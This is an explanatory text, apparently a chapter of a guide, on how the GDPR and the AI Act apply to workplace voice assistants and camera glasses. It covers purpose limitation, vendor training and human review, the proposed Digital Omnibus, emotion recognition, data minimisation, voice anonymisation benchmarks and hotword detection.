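"Improving productivity" is too vague to be a purpose under the GDPR, although many employers would give it as their reason for wanting an assistant, and it is a fair reason to buy one. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* gave "improving users' experience" as an example of wording that usually fails, and "improving productivity" has the same fault. It would cover drafting minutes, but also ranking engineers by how long they speak or counting how often a technician asks the glasses for help. Nobody could apply data minimisation to it either, because almost any information about staff might help make them more productive.

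An adequate statement for the meeting room could read:

> The assistant records project meetings when the chair has announced that they will be recorded. It uses the recording to draft a list of decisions, tasks, deadlines and main reasons. Participants correct the draft, and the project group uses the approved minutes to carry out the project. The firm does not use the recording, the transcript or the minutes to assess employees. Neither the firm nor its vendor uses them to train AI models.

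The last two sentences are worth including because appraisal and training are the uses employees are most likely to worry about, and because a works council can copy the wording into an agreement. They are not strictly necessary, since a specific purpose already excludes any use it does not mention.

Spoken commands to the room device need their own entry, with the purpose of carrying out the command. The glasses also need one, with the purpose of showing a technician instructions or letting a remote colleague see a fault. A single statement covering all three would have to be so general that it would rule out very few uses.

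### The four purposes of a voice assistant

The EDPB lists four common purposes for which voice assistants process data: carrying out requests, improving the assistant, identifying users, and building profiles for personalised content or advertising. Users can easily see the first but may not notice the other three, because the same spoken sentence can be used for all of them.

The EDPB accepts that a provider may rely on its contract with a registered user to carry out requests. For employees without such a contract, the firm has to rely on its legitimate interests, as it does for the minutes.

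A provider that uses recordings to improve its assistant needs a legal basis other than performance of the contract. In the EDPB's example, a user has to repeat a command three times because the assistant does not understand it. The provider sends the three recordings and their transcripts to human reviewers, who correct the text, and then adds the material to its training data. The user may well benefit, but the EDPB does not consider this processing necessary for the contract, because the assistant already works when the user gets it and people generally sign up for the service as it exists. Mentioning improvements in the terms, as providers often do, does not make the processing objectively necessary.

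The argument is stronger at work because the vendor's contract is with the firm, not the engineers. The vendor cannot rely on that contract to justify training on an engineer's voice, however the two companies word it.

Identifying a user by voice involves biometric data and, according to the EDPB, requires explicit consent, which raises problems when the firm wants to tell speakers apart. The EDPB accepts that profiling users to personalise a service can be an intrinsic part of that service, depending on what the provider promised, what an average user expects and whether the service would work without personalisation. Profiling for advertising never qualifies, because no user asks for advertising. A calendar assistant is probably permitted to learn which hours the department head keeps free, but a profile showing which technicians ask the most basic questions is not permitted, since no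 technician asked for that service.

Where a controller relies on consent, the EDPB wants a separate opt-in for each purpose, so that a user can, for example, allow voice identification and still refuse human review. Employees can rarely consent freely, so an employer gains little from asking them to consent to each of the four purposes. It still needs a separate setting for each one, because if a product bundles improvement with carrying out requests, the employer cannot use it to carry out requests without also allowing recordings to be used for improvement.

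### When a new purpose is compatible

The GDPR does not forbid every later use. Article 6(4) tells the controller what to consider, among other things, when it wants to use data for a purpose other than the original one:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, in particular its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they include special-category data or data about criminal offences
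- the possible consequences for those people
- the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)

The controller does not need the compatibility test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if a sufficiently protective EU or national law provides for it. Article 5(1)(b) also treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89. A vendor that only wants to improve its product cannot count on that exception. Even if a new use passes the test, Article 13(3) requires the controller to tell people about it before it begins.

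The CJEU applied the test in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database after a technical failure, and left the copy there until an ethical hacker found it. The court looked for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the later one. It saw such a link between performing the customers' contracts and correcting errors that affected their service. Keeping the copy after the tests had ended breached a separate principle, storage limitation.

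Suppose the transcript of the pump meeting is still on the server because the chair has not yet approved the minutes. Four people want to use it.

First, an engineer would like to add the transcript to a search tool for staff. If the tool helps the project group find out why it chose a particular pump, the link to the original purpose is close, and the participants would expect this use. That changes if all 200 employees can search every word. A participant who thought aloud in front of seven colleagues did not expect a stranger in another department to find the remark two years later by searching for the participant's name. Because the full transcript adds most of the risk but little that the project needs, the firm can make the tool compatible with the original purpose by indexing only the approved minutes and giving access only to people who work on the project.

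A department head asks for the same transcript to prepare a performance review. This purpose has almost no link to the original one, which was to record what the group decided about a pump. The employees depend on the firm, and the result could affect their pay. They also spoke after the firm had promised not to use the recording this way. The use is incompatible, and removing names would not help, because a review has to identify the person being assessed. A firm that wanted to assess people by their contributions to meetings would have to announce this purpose from the start and show that it is necessary. That would be difficult, and people would probably speak less openly in the meetings.

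The third request is harder. Someone finds a bypassed safety lock, and a manager remembers that an engineer mentioned it in the meeting. Most of the factors weigh against reusing the recording, because the consequences for the engineer could be severe and the original purpose was unrelated to discipline. But a bypassed lock can injure someone, and the firm has a specific reason to look at one particular passage.

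National law may settle the matter. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), one party to a building dispute wanted an electronic staff register as evidence of hours worked, although the employer kept the register for tax inspections. The CJEU treated this as a new purpose, which national procedural law could justify if the disclosure was necessary and proportionate. The national court also had to take account of the workers' interests and consider limiting the disclosure. The firm can follow the same approach in an internal inquiry, even though that is not a court case. It should first ask the engineer and inspect the lock. If it still needs the transcript and national law allows the use, it should extract only the relevant passage. It may not search a year of meetings for the word "bypass" to find suspects, because it would then be monitoring everybody without any prior suspicion.

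In the fourth request, the vendor asks for the transcript and the audio to train its speech model. On the facts here, this reuse is incompatible with the original purpose. The vendor could cite the Digi case because training also corrects errors, but the Hungarian company was repairing a service for the same customers whose data it used. A general speech model serves all the vendor's customers, and the engineers have no relationship with the vendor. The recording may also include health remarks such as the one about Jonas, and recordings are hard to remove from a trained model. If the assistant keeps misspelling the names of pumps, the firm can send the vendor a list of the names, which contains no personal data.

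### Training data and the people who review it

People may object when a vendor uses recordings of them to train its own software. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian without an Otter account, brought a proposed class action in the United States against the transcription company Otter.ai. The complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* alleges that the company's note-taker recorded a video call Brewer was on without his consent, and that Otter used such conversations to train its speech recognition. Otter's privacy policy disclosed that the company trained on audio after removing identifying details. The complaint disputes that this makes the speakers anonymous.

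These are allegations under American wiretapping and privacy law, so even a judgment for Brewer would not show what the GDPR permits. The dispute still matters to a European buyer because Brewer was a guest in someone else's meeting, like a customer on a call with the maintenance firm. Training on outsiders' data is harder to justify than training on account holders' data.

Removing identifying details is also difficult. The EDPB warns that both the voice and the content of a message can reveal who is speaking. It also cites research in which attackers reconstructed training data from a finished model. If someone withdraws consent to training, the provider must stop using that person's recordings for further training and delete them unless another purpose justifies keeping them. According to the EDPB, however, the provider does not have to delete a model it has already trained. An employee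 who objects after training therefore gets less protection than one whose employer never allowed recordings to be used for training.

Training a model often involves human reviewers, who label or correct its examples. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported on contract workers in Nairobi, Kenya, who labelled material from Meta's camera glasses. The workers described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and of bank cards. One clip showed a woman changing her clothes, filmed by glasses that a man had put down in a bedroom. Meta replied that, to improve its AI assistant, contractors sometimes review content people share with it, and that the company filters the material first, for example by blurring faces. Workers told the newspapers that the blurring sometimes failed.

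The reports rely largely on workers' accounts and do not establish how often reviewers saw such scenes. They also concern consumer glasses, and a business product may have different terms. But Meta did not dispute that people review some of the footage, and few wearers who ask their glasses a question would expect a stranger to look at the picture.

The EDPB recommends that reviewers receive only strictly necessary, pseudonymised data and that their contracts forbid them to identify anyone. These safeguards work better for a short spoken command than for video, because replacing the technician's name with a code does little if the image shows a customer's face or a control room with the company's name on the wall. The firm should therefore buy glasses only under terms that rule out human review for product improvement. If it needs the vendor to investigate a software fault, it can send a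 clip recorded for that purpose in an empty workshop.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus also covers how far companies may rely on legitimate interests to train AI. The European Commission published it on 19 November 2025 together with a separate Digital Omnibus on AI (McDermott, *EU proposes sweeping reforms to the GDPR, cookie rules, Data Act*). The AI omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The Digital Omnibus itself, which covers data, is still a proposal.

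The proposed GDPR changes included a new Article 88c, which would recognise the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show necessity and pass a balancing test, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. They would also have to provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

The member states first opposed the new Article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On 21 May a new draft again suggested that AI systems may rely on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). But Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that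 without Article 88c it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI. By September a leaked text from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, contained a successor called Article 88bis. The education unions' federation ETUCE called on member states to reject it in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026).

The member states kept Article 88bis in the negotiating position they adopted on 21 October 2026. As Cornelißen describes it, the article would let a company process personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. The balancing test would still apply, because it is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to AI processing on any legal basis. Training data could contain special-category data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them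 or, if this was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

Supporters' main argument is legal certainty. The think tank CERRE, in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), considers the uncertainty a real obstacle to European AI development and welcomes the confirmation that consent is not the only basis for large-scale training. It also warns that other parts of the Omnibus could create new uncertainty. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Aura Salla, one of the European Parliament's two negotiators, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne expects lower compliance costs and more innovation, according to White.

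The privacy organisation noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation". Its *AI* (2026) argues that the provision would make almost any processing lawful if it happens in the context of AI, including the use of decades-old chats and of data about people who were never customers. The organisation expects the largest American companies to benefit most, because few European firms have as much data or capital. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology, and Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, according to Ströbele Romero.

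The two sides partly disagree about what the text means. noyb reads it as presuming that the company's interest prevails, while Cornelißen finds that the balancing test survives. If the test survives, the change is smaller than noyb fears and perhaps smaller than supporters hope. Data protection authorities have already accepted AI development as a legitimate interest, although companies often find it hard to rely on in practice, as Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* points out. noyb has the stronger argument on safeguards, since the right to object under Article 21 already exists. Compelling grounds can override that right, so the member states' version seems to protect people less than the unconditional right in the Commission's proposal.

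*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, although noyb wrote that Germany supported it. Cornelißen reports that Germany mainly criticized weak protection of trade secrets. Its vote is therefore poor evidence of its view of AI training.

Opposition to the Commission's proposal continued in November. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the proposal weakens employees' data rights. One concern is access requests, which workers have used to discover misuse. On 19 November, a coalition of civil-society groups appealed to legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

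Parliament has yet to agree a position, and negotiations with the member states cannot start until it does. According to Ströbele Romero, Salla and her fellow negotiator Marina Kaljurand, who rejects compromises on data protection, had more than 1,500 amendments to work through and were aiming for February 2027. In early December the employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks in Parliament had paused after a split within the European People's Party, the largest group and Salla's own.

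A new legal basis would not by itself make a new purpose compatible with the old one, and a processor would still have to follow the maintenance firm's instructions. The member states' text would also exempt some recipients of pseudonymised data from the GDPR if they cannot identify anyone, but according to Cornelißen this exemption would not apply to processors. A contract that forbids training is therefore still worth having under either version of the law.

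### Transcribing words and analysing tone

A voice recording captures the speaker's tone as well as the words, so the EDPB wants controllers to be open about which aspects of the sound they analyse. It gives sentiment analysis as an example of a purpose far beyond what users reasonably expect.

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act goes further and prohibits anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, so the later postponement of other deadlines did not delay it. A company that breaches it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized firms.

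The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret both exceptions narrowly. A medical use has to be something like therapy, and general monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify. A safety use has to protect life and health, which excludes looking for nervous employees to prevent theft. Fatigue and pain are outside the ban because they count as physical states under the Act, not emotions. Glasses that warn a technician who is about to fall asleep on a ladder could therefore be lawful under the AI Act, but the firm would still need to justify processing the health data under the GDPR.

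According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. An assistant may transcribe "I have told you this three times" and note that somebody raised their voice, but it may not infer from the raised voice that the speaker is angry. On this reading, the ban would not cover software that reached the same conclusion from the written words alone. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and Article 5(1)(f) does not itself mention biometric data. Under the GDPR, scoring each engineer's mood would in any case be a new purpose, and it is not necessary for producing minutes.

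Newer models make it harder to separate summarising what people said from inferring how they felt. Older note-takers turn speech into text and then summarise the text, so the summarising program never receives the tone of voice. Some current models process the audio directly, so a manager could ask which participants sounded annoyed, even if the vendor does not advertise that function. The firm should find out which kind it is buying. The safest arrangement gives the summarising model only the transcript and blocks questions about participants' moods.

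### Building the purpose into the system

The firm can enforce part of its purpose statement by keeping the audio, transcripts, approved minutes and commands in separate stores, each with its own access rights. If the personnel department's software has no account on the transcript store, the department head's request for transcripts to use in a performance review fails even if nobody remembers the rule.

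Purpose labels allow finer control. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan, Srikant and Xu, 2002) proposed databases that store the permitted purposes alongside the data. In the firm's version, the system attaches a label such as "minutes, pump project" when it creates a transcript. Every program has to declare its purpose before it can read the transcript, and the system releases the text only if that purpose matches the label. Summaries and search indexes inherit the transcript's label so that they can't be used for purposes the transcript can't. The system logs each refusal. For a case like the bypassed lock, the firm can require two people, such as a manager and a member of the works council, to release one passage and record why.

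The contract should rule out training on recordings, and the settings should have it switched off. The EDPB also wants setup screens to present all options without visually favouring one. The firm's administrator should also check less obvious features that may share recordings. For example, a button that lets users rate a summary may send the recording to the vendor's reviewers along with the rating. If it does, the firm should hide the button.

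New features are difficult to control because a vendor can change a model on its own servers without installing anything at the firm. If the contract requires new features to arrive switched off, the firm can leave each one off until it has recorded a purpose for it. The administrator can also save a copy of the settings and compare it with the live settings after every update. Neither measure would reveal unreported changes on the vendor's servers. The firm depends on audits to detect those, and small customers may struggle to obtain them.

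Access controls have other limits. A program checks the purpose that a user declares, and a manager can declare a false one. Someone with legitimate access can photograph the screen or paste the text into an email, where the label no longer applies. Software also cannot stop a department head who was at the meeting from remembering, at the next appraisal, who argued against the new pump. Leaving names out of the minutes at least keeps that information from managers who were not there.

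## Data minimisation: how much sound and image to capture

If the firm films its pump meeting to produce the minutes, it breaches the GDPR's data minimisation principle, because nobody needs video of eight engineers to write down which pump they chose. This is true even if the firm encrypts the file, gives only the chair the key and uses the recording for nothing else. Those steps address security and purpose limitation, which govern who can access the data and what the firm may do with them. Data minimisation limits how much the firm may collect in the first place.

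### The necessity test

Article 5(1)(c) GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Adequate data are good enough for that purpose, so collecting too little can also be a fault. For example, if the assistant loses every sentence from the far end of the table, the minutes will misstate what the group decided. Relevant data have a real connection with the purpose, unlike a chat about the weekend.

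Under the necessity test in Recital 39, a controller should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The firm therefore has to compare the assistant with its alternatives. Because the test is limited to reasonable alternatives, the firm need not hire a stenographer to avoid using a microphone, but a small inconvenience does not justify recording people.

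How much sound and image to capture depends on the purpose. The glasses need to pick up the rattle of the pump if a remote colleague has to diagnose a worn bearing, but one photograph is enough for reading the serial number, and the microphone can stay off.

An employer would not escape the test by declaring that its purpose is "to keep a complete video record of meetings". Only video can achieve that, but it describes a method, and the employer would still have to say what it wants the record for. If the answer is "so that people know what they agreed to do", a list of tasks is the obvious alternative.

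### A ladder for the meeting room

The firm can arrange its options by how much they capture and keep, and start from the bottom:

1. No device. Somebody takes notes by hand. No vendor receives anything, but the note-taker follows the discussion less well, and the result depends on what one person thought important.
2. A push-to-talk button. The microphone works only while someone holds the button down. This is enough for commands, and the chair can use it to dictate each decision. People have to remember to press it, and anyone who cannot reach or hold it needs another way in. A hotword is more convenient but brings accidental recordings.
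3. Live captions that nobody saves. An engineer who is hard of hearing can follow the discussion. Speech recognition processes every word, possibly on a vendor's server, but leaves no record if the firm has set it up properly.
4. A summary only. The firm gets decisions, tasks and main reasons. The software still has to take in the whole discussion to write them, so the saving lies in what remains afterwards. Participants have to correct the draft before the transcript disappears, because afterwards they have nothing to check it against.
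5. A transcript. People can look up the exact wording of a technical requirement. They can also look up half-formed ideas, jokes and the remark about Jonas's hospital visit.
6. Audio. A listener can correct transcription errors and hear whether a remark was ironic. The file also contains everything a program needs to compute a voiceprint or guess at someone's mood.
7. Video with audio. Viewers can see a sketch on the whiteboard or the part somebody is holding up. They also see faces, clothes, who was looking at a phone, and visitors passing the glass door.

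To move up a rung, the firm should be able to name something it needs that the rung below does not provide. Firms often want video to capture the whiteboard, but the chair of the meeting can photograph it at the end, preferably with nobody in the picture. The summary is the highest rung the firm can justify for the pump meeting. Commands need only the button, and the disciplinary hearing stays on the bottom rung.

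The EDPB wants default settings to limit collection to the minimum the service needs, so the meeting-room device should start in button mode. The chair can switch it to summary mode for a project meeting. It should return to button mode automatically when the meeting ends, because people seldom remember to turn a setting back down.

### Why fewer bytes can mean more intrusion

Speech systems commonly sample sound 16,000 times a second and store each sample in 16 bits, or two bytes. An hour from one microphone, without compression, takes up

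16,000 × 2 × 3,600 = 115,200,000 bytes, or about 115 MB.

If the participants speak 150 words a minute between them, and a word with its space takes six bytes, the transcript of the same hour takes up

150 × 60 × 6 = 54,000 bytes, or 54 kB.

The transcript is about 2,100 times smaller than the audio, but much easier to search. In a year with 200 hours of meetings, the audio fills 23 GB, and a manager who wants to find every mention of Jonas would have to listen for weeks or run the files through speech recognition first. The transcripts take up 11 MB, small enough to attach to an email, and the search takes less than a second. A voiceprint can be smaller still. One made of 192 four-byte numbers takes up 768 bytes, as much as 128 words of transcript, and may be enough to recognise a person for years.

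Audio is still riskier to hold than a transcript in one respect, because anyone can transcribe it, but a transcript can't be turned back into the speaker's voice. The firm should therefore judge each rung by what someone could find out about a person and how much effort that would take, since storage size is a poor guide to either.

### Two French fines

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has penalised two employers that captured far more than they needed. It fined one of them, a property company, €40,000 on 19 December 2024. Two cameras had continuously recorded image and sound in areas where staff worked and took their breaks, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025) reports that the company wanted the cameras to prevent theft.

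The company had also installed software on some employees' computers that logged inactivity when someone did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, between 3 and 15 minutes. The software also regularly took screenshots of the computers of people working from home. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists data minimisation among the principles at issue, along with the rules on legal basis, information, security and impact assessments.

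According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company replied that the measures had lasted only eleven weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) gives a much longer period for the software, from September 2021 to October 2022. The design matters more than the duration, because neither tool suited its purpose. Sound does not show who took a laptop, and a camera in the break area mostly films people resting. The inactivity counter was not even adequate, since an estate agent who spends twenty minutes on the phone with a buyer is working but touches no keys.

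The second case concerned La Samaritaine, a Paris department store that had cameras disguised as smoke detectors in its stockrooms. The cameras could also record sound. The CNIL fined the store €100,000 in September 2025. According to the CNIL's *Hidden cameras*, an employer may film covertly in exceptional circumstances if the filming is temporary and follows a documented analysis. But the EDPB's *Hidden cameras* reports that the CNIL found the sound recording excessive and a breach of minimisation.

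The fines show that image and sound each need their own justification, even when one device captures both. They do not show that a meeting assistant is unlawful, because both employers recorded their staff far more aggressively than a firm that wants meeting minutes would. Laptop assistants that read the screen pose a similar risk to the screenshots, since an image of the whole screen captures whatever is open, such as a message from a doctor. If an engineer wants help with a spreadsheet, the assistant should see only the window the engineer has selected.

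### Filtering sound

Once the firm has chosen a level of capture, it can narrow what the device picks up. In its section on minimisation, the EDPB notes that a microphone may collect other people's voices along with the user's, and that background noise can reveal information such as a location even when nobody is speaking. It advises designers to consider technology that deletes background noise.

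Several microphones can work together as one directional microphone. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so if two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, a voice from the side reaches the nearer one about 0.3 milliseconds before the other. The device shifts the two signals until sound from the chosen direction lines up, then adds them. This makes sound from that direction louder and partly cancels sound from elsewhere. Other voices are still captured, more quietly. Glass walls can also reflect them so that they arrive from the chosen direction, and the method does not filter out colleagues whispering behind the speaker, because their voices come from the same direction.

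Noise suppression uses a neural network to split the mixed signal into short slices and narrow bands of pitch, estimate how much of each is speech, and turn down the rest. It works well on fans and keyboards, but a conversation by the door is harder to remove because it is speech too. The software has to identify which voice to keep, using either the direction of the sound or a stored sample of the speaker's voice. The second method would require the firm to collect voice samples from its staff in order to collect less sound, which is a poor trade-off for a room that eight people share.

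These filters can also miss a quiet speaker or cut off the beginning of a sentence, and a missing "not" reverses the recorded meaning of a decision. On the glasses, a filter that keeps only speech would delete the rattle of the bearing, the one sound the remote colleague needs. The technician should be able to switch the filter off for a few seconds, ideally with nobody else nearby.

The firm should also find out where the filter runs. If it runs on the vendor's server, background voices leave the firm's premises before the filter removes them.

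### Filtering images

The simplest way to limit what a camera films is to choose where it points. A camera that faces the whiteboard and away from the glass door does not film visitors, and a sliding lens cover blocks the view even if the software has a fault. Cropping a wide picture afterwards protects less, because the full image exists for a time and a change of settings can bring it back.

Lowering a camera's resolution makes faces harder to recognise only at a distance. A camera with a 90-degree view captures an area 6 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres. If the picture is 1,920 pixels across, a face 16 centimetres wide covers about 51 pixels, which is often enough for face recognition. At 640 pixels across, it covers about 17. But a face one metre from the lens still covers 51 pixels at the lower setting, and a technician wearing camera glasses is often that close to a customer. Lower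 resolution may also make the number on a valve illegible, so that the technician has to take more pictures. A single sharp image cropped to the valve captures less about people than a minute of low-resolution video.

Face blurring takes two steps. A detector finds the faces, and a second program smears or covers the pixels. The first step fails when a face is in profile, half hidden by a helmet or reflected in a steel door, and in video a rare failure soon becomes likely. Ten seconds at 25 frames a second make 250 frames. If the detector misses a face in 1 per cent of them, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one frame shows it clearly is

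1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

Real misses tend to come in runs, which lowers this figure but exposes the face for longer when a run occurs. The workers in Nairobi who labelled footage from Meta's glasses reported this kind of failure.

A light blur also leaves some of the pattern of a face in place, and a recognition program trained on blurred faces can learn to use it. A solid block over the face is safer, but colleagues will still recognise someone by a jacket, a walk or the name on a locker. Blurring reduces the harm if an image reaches strangers, but it does little to hide a person's identity inside a firm of 200 people.

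A firm can also extract the information it needs and discard the image. To book rooms, for example, it needs to know how many people are in the room. A sensor that outputs "8" and never stores a picture is enough for that purpose. In CNIL's *Smart glasses*, a 2026 compendium of positions taken by the G7 countries' data protection authorities, European regulators likewise want raw data deleted as soon as a device has extracted the necessary information.

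Some extracted features are riskier to keep than a head count. Many AI systems turn sound or images into long lists of numbers, which vendors sometimes describe as anonymous because no human can read them. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that a speech recogniser computes before it produces words. From these features, a simple classifier picked the right speaker out of 40 in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. A vendor that promises to keep "only features" may therefore still be keeping personal data.

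### Disguising a voice

Voice anonymisation changes a recording so that the speaker sounds like someone else while the words stay the same. Typical systems separate what a person says from how the voice sounds, replace the voice with an invented one and generate new speech. The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2020, measures how well these systems work.

The organisers assume that the attacker has recordings of the person and the same anonymisation software. The attacker trains a speaker-recognition program on speech disguised with that software, then compares each disguised recording with the known ones. The program scores every pair and accepts those above a threshold as the same speaker. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but fewer missed ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false and missed matches are equally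 frequent. At 0 per cent the attacker always recognises the speaker, and at 50 per cent the attacker does no better than chance, so a higher rate means more privacy. The word error rate measures how well the content is preserved. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so a lower rate is better.

*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2024 competition that turned speech into text and had a synthetic voice read the text aloud. The entry had an equal error rate of 49.5 per cent and a word error rate of 3.75 per cent, about twice the word error rate of untouched speech.

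Other good results weakened under stronger attacks. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited teams to break seven of the anonymisation systems. The best attackers cut the equal error rate by 25 to 44 per cent in relative terms, and the organisers concluded that they had overestimated the protection. The best systems still kept the rate above 25 per cent, which the organisers call moderate protection. The text-to-speech entry with 49.5 per cent was not among the seven, so its rate was measured against the weaker attacker.

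For 2026 the organisers added a stronger attacker to the competition. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues tested it on the baseline systems they give entrants for comparison. Kim and colleagues ran both versions of the test on their own system, which disguises speech live with a delay of 340 or 500 milliseconds. They used the longer delay.

| Speech | Test | Equal error rate (higher is more private) | Word error rate |
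|---|---|---|---|
| English, untouched | 2024 | 4.6% | 1.85% |
| English, transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 2024 | 49.5% | 3.75% |
| English, live system of Kim and colleagues | 2024 | 32.3% | 4.3% |
| English, the same live system | 2026 | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| English, untouched | 2026 | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| English, most private baseline | 2026 | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| English, least private baseline | 2026 | 4.7% | 10.0% |
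| German, untouched | 2026 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| German, transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 2026 | 47.3% | 31.3% |

The two years' results are not strictly comparable, since the 2026 test also pairs women's voices with men's. But the live system produced the same kind of speech in both years, and its equal error rate fell from 32 to 18 per cent. This seems to be mainly because the attacker had improved. A recording that the firm disguises today keeps the same disguise while attackers get better. The least private English baseline does more harm than good when used for minutes, because it gets one word in ten wrong and barely disguises the speaker. The German result should worry a firm whose staff speak German, because almost a third of the words come out wrong, although the voice is well hidden.

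The privacy figures also come from clean recordings of single speakers reading audiobooks, which are easier to anonymise than a meeting. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not yet apply directly to several people talking over each other, and that nobody has systematically tested them with noise, echo or compressed calls. They also warn that an average can hide individuals who remain easy to identify. In the pump meeting, an attacker who knows the attendance list has only eight candidates, and somebody who says "my technicians will need two days" reveals their department.

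For these reasons the firm should continue to treat disguised recordings as personal data. The EDPB mentions the "inherent difficulties of anonymising voice data" and doubts that a controller could satisfy an erasure request by anonymising a recording, though it accepts that better technology might change this.

The entry that hid voices best in 2024 kept the text, discarded the recording and generated a synthetic voice from the text. A firm that wants minutes can also keep only the text, without generating a voice. Disguising a voice makes more sense when someone must have audio, for instance when the vendor needs a sample to investigate a fault that nobody can re-enact.

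The competition also rewards systems for preserving emotion, which is useful for analysing customer calls. At work in the EU, preserving emotion is usually a disadvantage, because the AI Act generally forbids employers to infer emotions from a voice, and the EDPB gives the analysis of a speaker's mental state or possible illness as an example of what minimisation rules out. The text-to-speech entry's low score on this measure is therefore an advantage for the firm. A program recognised the emotion in the entry's output 31 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the original speech and 25 per cent for guessing among the four emotions.

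### Whether the assistant needs more context

Vendors and many users object to minimisation on the grounds that an AI assistant works better with more data. An assistant with audio of the whole meeting, a view of the whiteboard and access to everyone's email will identify "the old one" as the pump in building C. If minimisation makes the minutes wrong, the data also fail the GDPR's requirement that they be adequate.

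The objection is partly right. An assistant that hears only the last ten minutes of a meeting cannot record reasons that people gave earlier and did not repeat, and a remote colleague cannot identify a fault from a picture with the faulty part cropped out. But the voice research suggests that some context is less useful. In the 2024 competition, the text-to-speech entry removed the speaker's voice and most of the emotion, and a speech recogniser still got more than 96 per cent of the words right. The minutes therefore do not need the sound of a particular person's voice. The German figures show that the method of removing it matters, so this supports discarding the audio after transcription rather than garbling it beforehand.

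Much of the context that does help contains little personal data. The firm can give the assistant the agenda, the equipment list and the approved minutes of the last meeting so that it can work out what "the old one" refers to. The same applies to the glasses, which may contain a satellite positioning receiver and motion sensors as well as a camera and microphones. CNIL warns in *Smart glasses* that raw motion data can reveal a wearer's mood or state of health. Location would help the assistant load the right drawings, but so would the work order number, which does not record the technician's movements.

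The same compendium notes that several jurisdictions prohibit collecting data "just in case" they prove useful later. A vendor who says that more context generally improves its product is making a "just in case" argument. The claim doesn't show that more context would improve this firm's minutes, which the firm can test cheaply before it buys.

The firm could ask a few employees to act out three meetings from a script with a known list of decisions, tasks and deadlines. It would then run the assistant on each meeting with different inputs: the last ten minutes only, the whole discussion, the whole discussion with the equipment list, and the whole discussion with both the equipment list and video. It would count the items each version missed or got wrong. The script should include a quiet speaker, several accents and at least one decision that the group reverses, because these are most likely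 to cause errors when less is captured. If adding video to the equipment list corrects no further errors, the camera stays covered. If the ten-minute version misses half the reasons for the decisions, the firm can use that result in its impact assessment as evidence that it needs to record the whole discussion.

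## Hotword detection: how a device decides when to record

The button mode suits the meeting room but not the glasses, because a technician with both hands inside a pump cannot press a button. The usual alternative is a hotword, but the software that recognises it makes two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, the device activates although nobody said the hotword, and it records people who did not ask to be recorded. In a false rejection, somebody says the hotword but the device does not activate.

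### From sound to a confidence score

Apple's *Hey Siri*, published in October 2017, describes an early detector for phones and watches. The hardware is long out of date, but the principle has lasted. Together with a later description by Apple, it gives these steps:

1. The microphone samples the sound, and the device keeps the most recent stretch in its buffer.
2. The software divides the sound into frames of about 0.01 seconds and calculates how strong each range of pitch is in each frame. These numbers are the acoustic features.
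3. A small neural network takes in about twenty frames at a time, or 0.2 seconds of sound. It estimates how likely they are to belong to each of about twenty classes, such as one part of the "s" in "Siri", silence, or other speech.
4. The software combines the estimates over time into one confidence score, which is high only if the right sounds came in the right order.
5. If the score passes a threshold, a larger network checks the same stretch of sound.
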